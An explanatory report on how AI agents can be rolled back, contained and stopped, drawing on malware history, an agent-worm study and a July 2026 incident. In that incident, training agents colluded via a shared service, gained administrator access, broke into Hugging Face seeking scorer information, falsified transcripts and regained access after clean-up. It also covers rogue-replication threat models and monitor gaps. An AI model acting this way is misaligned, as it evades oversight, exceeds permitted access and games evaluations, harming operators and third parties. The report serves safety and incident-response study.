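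Other tools cover less. When Anthropic added checkpoints to its coding agent Claude Code in September 2025, users could undo the agent's edits to files, but not their own edits or changes made by commands the agent ran in a terminal. Such a command can delete a whole folder, so the checkpoints could fail to reverse the most destructive actions. Anthropic recommended using them together with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of a project's files.

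A company could record more of an agent's actions, as Retro does, and accept slower computers and larger logs, but it still could not take back a message or shut down a copy of the agent on somebody else's server. People can partly make up for some outside actions, for example by refunding a payment or sending a correction. These remedies need the cooperation of the person or company at the other end, and no similar procedure exists for a copy of an agent on a stranger's computer.

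### A restart that lasts a few minutes

The Mirai botnet of 2016 shows that restoring a machine may achieve little if the weakness that let the malware in remains. A botnet is a network of infected devices that one operator can command. Mirai infected routers, internet-connected cameras and digital video recorders, and its operators used them to flood websites with traffic. It got in by trying 62 common factory-set usernames and passwords, according to *Heightened DDoS Threat Posed by Mirai and Other Botnets*, an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The person believed to have written Mirai claimed it had infected more than 380,000 devices.

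The Mirai malware existed only in a device's working memory, so restarting an infected camera removed it. This is about the simplest rollback possible, because the camera already stores its own clean state. But other infected devices were constantly scanning the internet for more devices to infect. Experts told Krebs on Security (2016), a security news site, that a vulnerable device could be infected again within minutes of a restart. They did not give an average, but even if reinfection took an hour, a camera restarted once a week would be infected for almost the whole week.

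CISA therefore told owners to disconnect the device, restart it, change the password and only then reconnect it. The new password removes the device from Mirai's targets but doesn't affect the other infected devices.

Changing the password did not block every later attack. Somebody published Mirai's source code at the end of September, and by late November a related program was infecting home routers through a software flaw that a strong password does not protect against. Although people did the adapting in this case, an owner who had followed the October instructions perfectly could still have been vulnerable in November.

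### Instructions that survive in an agent's notes

A restart is even less useful if the agent has saved the cause of the problem and reads it again afterward. Many AI agents keep notes in files, such as task lists or user preferences, to keep track of their work across restarts. The software that runs the agent feeds these files to the model at the start of a session or at regular intervals.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, May 2026) showed that a worm could use these notes to spread. An attacker places text where an agent will read it, such as a shared chat. The agent mistakes the text for an instruction and saves it in its notes. Later the software loads the notes, and the agent follows the instruction again and posts it where another agent will read it. The worm needs no flaw in the program's code, because the agent uses only abilities its owner gave it.

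Zha and Wang tested three open-source systems for running agents on isolated networks, using their own accounts. In each system, and in a test that mixed systems, the instructions passed through a chain of three agents with no human involvement after the first message. They found 31 kinds of saved file or other stored text that could carry such instructions.

Turning off messaging stopped the worm's instructions from spreading, but they stayed in an agent's notes. When file writing was turned off instead, the instructions could still spread but did not persist. Turning off both stopped the worm, but it also stopped the agents from doing their normal work.

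An owner who reinstalls the agent's software and then restores its old notes also restores the worm. Deleting all the notes removes that copy but also everything useful in them, and the agent may still find the original message in the shared chat. The owner needs to know which notes came from a trustworthy source, and most backups don't record this.

Zha and Wang propose a defence in which software labels any file that outside text may have influenced, and withholds that file from the model while the agent can still take risky actions, such as sending messages. The agent cannot change the files that define its role. It can suggest new long-term memories, but separate software accepts only short, structured entries that contain no instructions. After the agent reads something from outside, such as a web page, it can summarise or analyse the text but needs approval for risky actions.

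They prove that a worm of this kind cannot complete its cycle if every relevant read and action goes through these checks and the agent cannot remove the labels itself. In their tests, the defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated. But they tested it on only one of the three systems and have not yet published how much it slows the agent down. It could also be inconvenient, because they count sending a message as a risky action. An agent that reads a customer's email might therefore need somebody's approval before replying.

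The study reports whether each attack worked but gives few details about how many times the researchers tried it. The two models it names, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the malicious instructions every time, but both are small models from earlier generations, and current models may be harder to fool. But if one does accept such an instruction, restarting it will not help unless somebody also cleans its notes.

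### Withdrawing a model

Companies can also roll back models. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. It could do this for everyone because ChatGPT ran on OpenAI's own servers and the company still had the older weights.

Restoring the old version stopped the new one from giving more bad advice, but did not undo the effects of advice that people had already followed. It also did not change the training methods that had produced the update, so the flattery could have returned if OpenAI had trained the next version in the same way. OpenAI wrote afterwards that several changes might have combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

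A developer can't roll back published weights, because the copies are on other people's computers. Anyone who prefers the withdrawn version can keep running it, and so can an AI agent that has installed the weights on a machine it broke into.

### What a reset leaves in the weights

Developers often train AI agents on simulated computers, which they reset after each attempt. The reset deletes the files the agent created and repairs anything it broke. But training also changes the model's weights so that successful behaviour becomes more likely. If an agent finds a file with the answers to its test, copies them and gets a high score, the next attempt starts on a clean computer but with a model that is slightly more likely to look for the answers.

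The developer can undo this by going back to weights saved before the agent learned the habit, but it is hard to know which ones to choose. Retro can find every program that read a particular file, but a developer can't inspect the weights to find when an agent became more willing to cheat. Developers usually test the saved versions instead, and a model that recognises the test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Going back also discards anything useful the model has learned since. More training may suppress the habit instead, but the developer has to test whether it worked, and resetting the simulated computer does nothing to suppress the habit.

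## The agents that returned after a rebuild: OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In early July 2026 OpenAI took a compromised piece of software offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests that relied on it. Within two days, AI agents were misusing the new version much as they had misused the old one. A few days later they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI began a second cleanup on 19 July and also stopped using the model behind most of the activity.

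Most of the public information about OpenAI's two clean-ups comes from OpenAI's own technical report on its mistakes and repairs, published on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) independently checked part of that account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' messages and reasoning, focusing on those from 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded its repairs from the investigation.

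### Notes in a shared service

OpenAI trains and tests many agents at once, each on its own isolated computer. In many of these runs, OpenAI did not intend the agents to communicate with each other or reach the internet. But the agents needed to install software, which they got from a service that OpenAI ran for all of them.

On 12 May an agent in training needed a file it could not get, so it left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and started adding their own. The service became a message board, and by 26 May agents had also used it to reach the internet. One team at OpenAI noticed both the message board and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board.

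Training reinforced some of this behaviour. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack and found that unauthorised communication happened at about the same rate throughout, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data with each other, became much more common. Agents also became more likely to probe the systems around them.

On 26 June, agents taking a security test called ExploitGym gained administrator access to the service. ExploitGym tests whether agents can break into practice programs, and OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to measure its models' full abilities. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff on call traced the activity to the test and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the test, and it ran for another week.

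### The first clean-up

On 4 July the service failed because the agents were using it so heavily. Responders investigated the next day and found an account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised and programs that agents had installed. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' login details and blocked the route to administrator access. A rebuilt version came online early on 6 July, and security tests resumed on 7 July.

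The responders competently repaired the damage they knew about. They closed the known way in before restarting the tests, and OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the fresh version contained none of the old messages. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the loss of the message board as an unintended side effect of the rebuild.

At first the repair held, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through the service failed on 6 July. Another attempt succeeded just after midnight UTC on 8 July, when the rebuilt service had been online for about 47 hours. By that afternoon, agents were again using the service to leave each other messages, but by a different method.

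### What the rebuild missed

The agents did not need the old messages to start again. PHASEONE10841, an agent named after its task, set up the main new message board after concluding that the task was impossible. It noticed that other agents were using the same service and posted a request for help. Some agents had started a smaller board a few hours earlier, but PHASEONE10841 did not know about it, so agents came up with the idea at least twice in a day.

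About 95% of the agents in the later attack ran on an internal research model that remained in use after the rebuild. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate, and some of that training took place while the old message board existed. OpenAI thinks agents first improvised channels like the board because they had learned to collaborate in runs that allowed it, and that further training then reinforced the habit.

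The test also gave agents the same reason to cheat as before. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the new board. OpenAI had restarted the test with tens of thousands of agents, so even a rare behavior was likely to appear somewhere. Once one agent had started a board, others only had to find it. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

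Nobody has shown how much each of these causes contributed. The remaining 5% or so of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public, so the research model was not the only one that took part, although joining an existing board is easier than inventing one. Judged by the four conditions for rollback, the first clean-up restored a clean state but left the cause active and another way in open.

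### The break-in at Hugging Face

By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and roughly 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that most were looking for information about how OpenAI would score the test. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained this way. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

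Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers and downloaded four private collections of code. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed later that month that they had also used other people's accounts on four other online services, one to relay traffic and another to store data.

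Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI monitoring. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company fixed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen login details. It then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events, which took hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models refused to help because the logs were full of attack commands, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

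Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July, but most of the activity had stopped by then. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running simultaneously. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them. OpenAI had not yet discovered the attack, so their stopping was apparently luck. The lockout is therefore weak evidence of how Hugging Face would have coped with all 700 agents.

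The repairs at Hugging Face also could not reach the source of the attack. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind the agents, and that model was still in use at OpenAI.

### Another return on 19 July

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. By then OpenAI's agents had returned to OpenAI's systems, where on 13 July they had regained administrator access to the rebuilt service. The first clean-up had removed that access.

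On 19 July agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the service, and used it to become administrators again. The earlier agents did not need to be running. The material apparently dated from after the first clean-up, so responders had not overlooked it on 5 July. It had built up because nobody knew the agents were back.

A security alert went off at 12:03 UTC that day, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had taken control of a research cluster (a group of linked servers) and read 956 stored secrets, including login details for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The next day, responders found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. Almost ten weeks after the first note on the message board, the two companies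 realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

### The second clean-up

This time OpenAI stopped the test and kept it off. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created and disabled 311 stores agents had used for messages. They also began rebuilding the compromised cluster and its storage, and arranged the removal of files agents had put on another company's service.

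By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all known work using the model or others in its family and locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) that was still handling a little traffic.

| | First clean-up, 5–7 July | Second clean-up, from 19 July |
|---|---|---|
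| Shared service | Rebuilt, with the known flaw blocked | Removed from the research environment |
| Agents' messages | Erased as a side effect | 311 message stores disabled |
| Agents' access | Login details cancelled | 22 administrator accounts removed and affected servers rebuilt |
| The test | Restarted on 7 July | Blocked |
| The model | Left in use | Shut down, with its weights locked away |

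Both clean-ups repaired the environment in which the agents worked, and the second also removed the source of their behaviour. Locking away the model would not have been enough without the repairs, because the agents that regained access on 19 July ran on a different model and relied on what earlier agents had left behind.

The second clean-up was also more disruptive. OpenAI paused some of its AI training for two weeks, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI also took ten days from the alert to find the last checkpoint, even though it controlled the computers its models ran on. OpenAI does not suggest that an agent made or hid this checkpoint, so staff may simply have missed it.

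### Persistence and adaptation, but no known copying of weights

The leftover material is the clearest evidence of persistence, but agents also passed on their work deliberately. The agent PHASEONE10841 gave its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget, and that agent went on to coordinate hundreds of others. On 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another, so some agents began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. Wijk and colleagues saw a later group of agents rediscover the board and take up the same practice.

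Learned habits are a weaker form of persistence, because a model does nothing until somebody runs it. If OpenAI had not restarted its tests on 7 July, the rebuilt service would probably have stayed clean. The agents' first return was therefore partly like the earlier example in which a shop's timer restarted a faulty agent every night. But the shop's owner could see each morning that the database was missing, while OpenAI did not know when it restarted its agents that they were likely to misuse the service again.

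The agents also adapted. After OpenAI blocked the ways they had been communicating and reaching the internet, they found new ones. They may not have known about the block, because an agent can get around one simply by trying one method after another. Either way, the responders' fix worked for less than two days.

They were less resourceful when Hugging Face locked them out. One agent took the error message to mean that the service was overloaded, and decided to wait. Another posted on the message board that a login no longer worked. The main coordinators had stopped running by then, so this is limited evidence of how the whole group would have reacted. But nothing in it suggests that the agents understood that people were trying to remove them, or that they fought back.

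No public evidence shows that any agent copied a model's weights out of OpenAI. The company's technical report describes agents taking data, code and login details, but does not mention weights. Wijk and colleagues could not check this independently, because their investigation did not cover the extent of the compromise. The agents left programs on Hugging Face's servers that carried out commands, but the models that chose the commands ran on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could therefore stop the agents by stopping its own test.

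Participation in the attack spread from agent to agent. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, usually after reading other agents' posts. But participation could only spread to agents that OpenAI had already launched. When many of them stopped on 12 July, the others could not start replacements. The agents were closer to a persistent human intruder than to a worm, although they could work in hundreds of places at once.

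### How much the recovery proves

Both companies recovered, and the damage was limited. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face recovered a record of roughly 17,600 actions from the attack, most of which failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, pointed out that the agent had sent the cloud system every destructive command in a mode that only simulates the result (Fortune, 2026).

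This is good evidence that the agents were not trying to cause damage. It is weaker evidence that the defences would have prevented damage, because the agents had enough access to do much more harm. Hugging Face's recovery was easier partly because the intruders were looking for information and chose not to delete things.

OpenAI also argues that the safeguards on its products would have caught the behaviour. In preliminary tests after the incident, agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

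If that is right, the incident mostly shows the danger of testing capable agents without the usual protections, and customers' agents are much less likely to behave as these did. That is plausible, though OpenAI ran these tests itself and already knew what the agents had done. Alerts also help only if people act on them. Staff had one on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and correctly identified the message board, but let the test continue. OpenAI has since changed its rules on when staff must pause a test.

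Investigators also need accurate records to know what to repair. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they studied, apparently to test whether they could fool the automated scorer. All the cases found were small and easy to spot, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. These accounts are hard to reconcile without knowing exactly which logs each one refers to.

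Although it recovered, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and expected other models, including open-weight ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Researchers doubt that better security controls alone will prevent a repeat, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the independent investigators agreed that the incident was a major warning shot and wrote that it "might be the last one we get". OpenAI had already missed two smaller warnings, in late May and on 27 June, when its staff saw agents using the message board.

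## Removing the cause of a harm that keeps acting

When OpenAI put its rebuilt service back online on 6 July 2026, the research model behind most of the trouble was still in use. Computer security teams try to avoid this mistake by working in three steps. Containment stops the cause from spreading, eradication removes every copy that is active or could become active again, and recovery then restores damaged systems and data.

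### Why repairs come last

Suppose a worm has infected all 100 computers in an office and the staff can rebuild ten a day. If they disconnect every computer until all of them are clean, they finish in ten days. If they instead reconnect each computer as soon as they have rebuilt it, without fixing the flaw the worm exploits, the 90 infected computers can reinfect the first ten that evening. The staff may then spend the next day rebuilding the same ten, and the infection can settle at a steady level instead of ending.

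Repairing too early can also destroy the means of repair. A company that connects its only clean backup to a network where an intruder is still active may lose the backup.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put containment, eradication and recovery into a single phase in its 2012 guide to handling incidents. The latest revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), makes recovery a separate function from the response to the attack. Nelson and colleagues write that in 2012 most incidents were narrow and teams usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so a company is more likely to have restored and infected machines running at the same time.

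Teams can't always follow the order strictly. A hospital can't leave its computers off for three weeks while investigators search them all, so staff might first restore the most important ones on a separate network. Containment also disrupts ordinary work, and somebody has to be willing to order it. According to Nelson and colleagues, most organisations' incident policies cover who has the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment.

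### Cutting off Conficker

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread between Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had just patched. In January 2009, a third of machines still lacked the patch. By then, a newer version of the worm could also spread through USB sticks and weakly protected shared folders. The worm turned off Windows updates and blocked security companies' websites, which made it harder to remove.

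The Conficker worm's creators needed to send instructions to infected machines without using a fixed address that defenders could block. Each machine therefore generated a list of 250 new domain names every day and tried to contact them. Defenders had to block all 250 every day, because the creators needed to register only one to reach the machines.

In late January 2009 the Conficker Working Group set out to do that. Its members included Microsoft, antivirus companies, researchers, the registries that sell domain names, and ICANN, which coordinates the domain-name system. They worked out which names the worm would generate and registered or blocked them in advance. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), written for ICANN, describes a containment effort that lasted nearly a year.

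*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that the group mostly succeeded in separating the worm from its owners. But small errors on two occasions in March let the owners update some of the infected machines. The new version generated 50,000 domain names a day across about a hundred endings such as ".com", and could also pass updates directly from one infected machine to another. In April the owners used it to sell fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and close to a million people bought it.

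The list of names gave defenders a central point to attack, but they could use it only because registries around the world cooperated. Once the defenders owned the names, infected machines contacted the defenders' servers, known as sinkholes, which recorded each attempt. The worm kept running and infecting new machines, but its creators could no longer send instructions to most of the infected machines.

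The sinkhole's records also let Asghari and colleagues measure unusually clearly how fast people remove a worm that its creators have abandoned. They studied 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. Infections peaked around the end of 2010, long after the patches were available. They then fell by 37% a year in the median country. At that rate, a million infected machines would take about ten years to fall to 10,000. Six years after the defenders set up the sinkhole, nearly a million machines were still infected.

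Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had national programmes to speed up the cleanup of infected machines. The programmes told internet providers which customers had infected machines, and some also helped those customers clean them. Asghari and colleagues expected infections to fall faster in these countries, but found no visible effect on Conficker's growth, peak or decline. Only seven of the 62 countries had such a programme, so the comparison could have missed a small effect. Staff at the German centre also said that much of the country's response to Conficker came before the centre opened.

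Internet providers may have ignored the Conficker worm because the working group had already neutralised it. Two North American providers that did warn their customers reported that some customers ignored repeated messages and others caught the worm again soon after removing it. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the use of the old Windows versions it infected, so some of the apparent clean-up may have been people throwing away old computers.

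The remaining infections still mattered, because a machine open to one worm is usually open to others. About 15% of the internet addresses infected by GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous criminal network, also showed signs of Conficker. This may overstate the overlap, because several computers can share an address and addresses get reassigned. A day-by-day comparison gave 6%, which Asghari and colleagues still considered large.

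### Emotet's return

Unlike Conficker, which its creators abandoned, Emotet was an active criminal business. Its operators infected computers through malicious email attachments and sold access to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. On 27 January 2021 Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced that authorities from eight countries had taken control of the servers that ran the network of infected computers.

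The police then used Emotet's own update system to send the infected machines a program that uninstalled the malware on 25 April. A few servers were enough to reach machines all over the world, and the police did not have to persuade each owner to clean up. The Conficker Working Group could not have done this so easily, because Conficker accepted only updates signed with its creators' secret key.

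In mid-November 2021, security researchers saw Emotet spreading again. TrickBot, another criminal network, was installing a new version of Emotet on computers it already controlled. Police in Ukraine had arrested people during the January operation, but others evidently still had the program and the contacts to rebuild the business.

The takedown was still worthwhile, since it gave potential victims almost ten months without one of the most damaging criminal networks of the time. But the police removed the copies and not everyone who could make more. Someone who released an AI agent could likewise start again after a complete clean-up, if they still had its software and an open-weight model to run it.

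### When the intruder reacts

Barracuda Networks sold email gateways, devices that check an organisation's incoming mail for spam and malware. In May 2023 the company discovered that intruders were breaking in through a flaw in the gateways, and investigators traced the first break-ins to October 2022. Barracuda identified the flaw on 19 May, released a patch the next day, and sent out further fixes to cut off the intruders.

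The security firm Mandiant, which investigated for Barracuda, reported that the intruders responded within days by changing their malware and adding new ways of staying on the devices. Between 22 and 24 May they stepped up their activity against victims in at least 16 countries. Mandiant concluded that they were spying on behalf of China.

On 6 June Barracuda told owners of compromised gateways to replace them immediately, whatever patches they had installed. The patch closed the original way in, but an attacker who had already controlled the device might have left another. Searching each gateway for hidden changes would have been slower and less certain to work than replacing it.

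Replacement was practical because Barracuda knew who its customers were, and only about 5% of active gateways showed signs of compromise. But Mandiant later found that the intruders had hidden malware among the saved settings on a small number of gateways. An owner who copied those settings to the replacement would have installed the malware there too.

### AI agents that nobody controls

An AI agent that runs its own copy of a model may have no control channel to cut and no operators to arrest, and there may be no single manufacturer that can trace the machines it runs on.

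In November 2024, METR published an early detailed account of this danger, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, by Clymer, Wijk and Barnes. They considered agents that obtain a model's weights, earn money through work or fraud, and spend it on computing power to run more copies. They found no decisive barrier to this happening at scale. The agents might avoid shutdown by spreading over many small, hidden computing clusters that authorities would struggle to find. The authors did not fully agree on how serious the threat was.

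In 2024, this scenario rested mostly on reasoning about future models. Experiments have since shown agents breaking into machines set up for the tests and copying models onto them, and some AI worms run entirely on machines they have captured. Agents' ability to earn enough money to keep running while avoiding the authorities has been tested less.

Later work pays more attention to who could intervene. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that even the most capable models are small enough to run on a cluster that no authority monitors. Authorities might still stop the weights from spreading further if only a limited group had them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a legal complication. An agent's copies may outlive the task they were made for, and people could still trace their actions to the organisation that first deployed them, even if it believed it had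 shut them all down.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) applies the security teams' order of work to such agents. Containment would target what the AI needs to operate, mainly data centres, networks and electricity. This stage could succeed without destroying the AI, as long as the AI could no longer act freely. People would then have to neutralise it before lifting the restrictions. If they reconnected the networks while dormant copies were still on scattered devices, they would face the original problem again after going through the disruption of a shutdown.

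Gruetzemacher recommended different measures for accidents and for an AI that resists. In an accident, agents might interact so fast that people lose control of them, even though no agent is trying to escape. Automatic circuit breakers could interrupt the interaction, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. The interruption stops the harmful process, so people can reset the system quickly. Against an AI that works around each measure, people would need to escalate step by step and keep the restrictions in place until they had confirmed that the threat was gone.

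Responders may not know at first which of these they are facing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the US research organisation RAND ran four times, in which participants played senior US officials dealing with a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting alone. Many thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible once it had spread as far as in the scenario, though this view partly reflects the scenario's late starting point. Participants concluded that they would have needed a detailed plan before the attack.

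Another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Somani and colleagues warned that containment might fail if an AI gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed. They recommended that developers agree on rules for escalating an alarm, practise them regularly and prepare containment measures that work quickly.

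OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind for its own systems. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), staff who receive an alert about an agent must pause the agent unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule would have helped in June 2026, when staff let the security test continue.

The rule depends on the alarm going off. Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 with 40 simulated attacks, running the monitor ten times on each. It never detected 20 of the attacks, and it detected only eight in all ten runs.

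### Measures of last resort

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined for RAND what the US government could do if everything else had failed. In the scenario, the AI has spread, or is about to spread, around the world, can keep running without human maintenance, and is an imminent danger to humanity or the government. Vermeer considered only measures with worldwide reach that the United States might carry out quickly and alone.

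| Measure | What it would do | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | Send out electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics and power grids | Buildings shield computers, and other countries might think they were under nuclear attack |
| Stopping internet routing | Make the largest networks withdraw the directions that data follows | Many of these networks are outside the US, and the AI might set up other routes |
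| Shutting down the domain-name root servers | Stop computers from finding the addresses behind names | The AI could use numerical addresses directly |
| Disconnecting exchange points and undersea cables | Break the physical links between networks | There are too many links, including private ones and satellites |
| Releasing programs to fight the AI | Use up its computing power, or find and delete its copies | The programs might lose, or escape control themselves |

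The electromagnetic pulse has the worst balance of likely benefits and drawbacks. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A metal-sided building without windows would weaken the pulse inside it tenfold. Power lines are more vulnerable, so the attack might leave people without electricity while an AI restored itself from backups. Nobody can find out how well the attack would work without carrying it out.

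Shutting down the internet would be difficult because its designers built it to survive the loss of individual parts. The root servers are the most promising target because only 12 organisations run them and nine have their headquarters in the United States. But many networks keep copies of the root servers' information, so most lookups would keep working for about a day without them. The physical network has more than 1,500 exchange points and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic but leave some connections working.

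Shutting down the internet would do much of its harm to people, because banking, traffic control, public safety and industrial equipment rely on it. The shutdown would also only contain the AI, so somebody would still have to find and remove the copies. Vermeer notes that people would have to coordinate that work without the internet.

Programs that fight the AI seemed more promising to Vermeer, though highly speculative. One kind would copy itself and use up computing power so that the AI couldn't use it. Another would search for the AI's copies and delete them. These programs could run on whole data centres, while the AI might be limited to stolen machines. But the restrictions needed to keep such a program under human control might also prevent it from defeating the AI.

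In 2003 an unknown author tried a simple version of this by releasing Welchia, a worm that removed another worm, Blaster, from Windows computers and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia produced so much traffic searching for new machines that it disrupted networks.

Vermeer concluded that none of these measures was likely to be reliable, that governments should plan a joint response in advance, and that preventing such a crisis was of the highest importance. The study deliberately left out smaller measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, and considered a far more capable AI than the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Defenders have much better options while an agent is still on a few known machines.

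### Who may order a stop

Even a technically simple shutdown needs somebody with the authority to order it. In June 2026 the US government used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because people had found a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a filter to block the method.

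*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study, used this episode to show that the government had to use a power designed for another purpose. A presidential order signed a week earlier had recognised the risks of advanced AI and agents but did not specify who could halt these systems. The order to Anthropic could work because one company controlled the models. An order to stop an agent running on thousands of captured machines would have to go to others, such as cloud companies, network operators or the machines' owners.

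Perez examined 40 laws, standards and similar documents on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explained how the parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must keep, or when the system may start again. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" but gives little detail about who may use it and when.

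The study also used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. People mostly lacked the legal or institutional power to act when the harm involved information, money or society, and the technical ability when it was physical or involved AI agents. These are language models' judgements about what would have been possible, so this difference is more informative than the exact percentage. It suggests that a new law alone would not do much about agents that people don't know how to stop.

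People may fail to stop a harm even when they have a working stop button and clear authority to use it. Perez describes a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. People walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button, which anyone was allowed to use. The man later died. Needlessly stopping an escalator or ordering the shutdown of a widely used AI service can also injure people.

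Political interest in a stop mechanism grew after the attack on Hugging Face. The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in Congress in July, and in August *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, pointed out that a person who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony. Perez would go further and require developers and other companies to maintain the ability to stop an agent wherever possible. He would also give the authorities emergency powers over the infrastructure that agents run on, and a right to see the evidence needed to decide whether to use those powers. A government could then order a cloud company to close an account, but it would still have to find out which one.

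### What an agent cannot do without

People could probably remove many uncontrolled agents, because an agent needs computing power, a way to pay for it or steal it, and access to other systems, and each of these depends on somebody who can refuse.

According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), it is relatively straightforward to shut down an AI agent by cutting off its computing power while it is in a few data centres, but much harder once it has spread to personal computers. The study therefore recommends strong identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and freelance work websites. An agent that failed these checks would find it harder to rent a server, hold money or earn more.

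In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a US research group, proposed a stricter control, under which advanced AI chips would run only with a valid licence. The authorities could disable the chips by withholding it. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist, but that manufacturers would have to harden them against tampering and countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate. Licensing would not help with chips already in use, or with a small model running on household devices.

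Companies can also cut off an agent's access. The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the login details an agent needs. An operator can stop a single request, one agent or everything on a company's account. MuleSoft's parent company, Salesforce, says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. This protects the services behind those login details, but a copy of the agent running elsewhere could still get in with other stolen passwords.

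An agent that avoids one of these controls often becomes more exposed to another. If it rents servers, it needs money and leaves payment records, and the hosting company can remove it. If it steals computing power, it needs no money, but the machines' owners may notice the load, install a patch or replace them. It can avoid attention by using only a little of each machine's power, but then it works and spreads more slowly.

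Many worms have died out or shrunk to a nuisance. Administrators cleared the Morris worm from most of the early internet within days by sharing instructions for stopping it. After its peak, Conficker declined by more than a third each year as people replaced the old computers it could infect, even though national clean-up programmes made no visible difference. An agent that can find new flaws or switch to a newer open-weight model would be less likely to fade away like this, but one that can't would gradually lose its targets.

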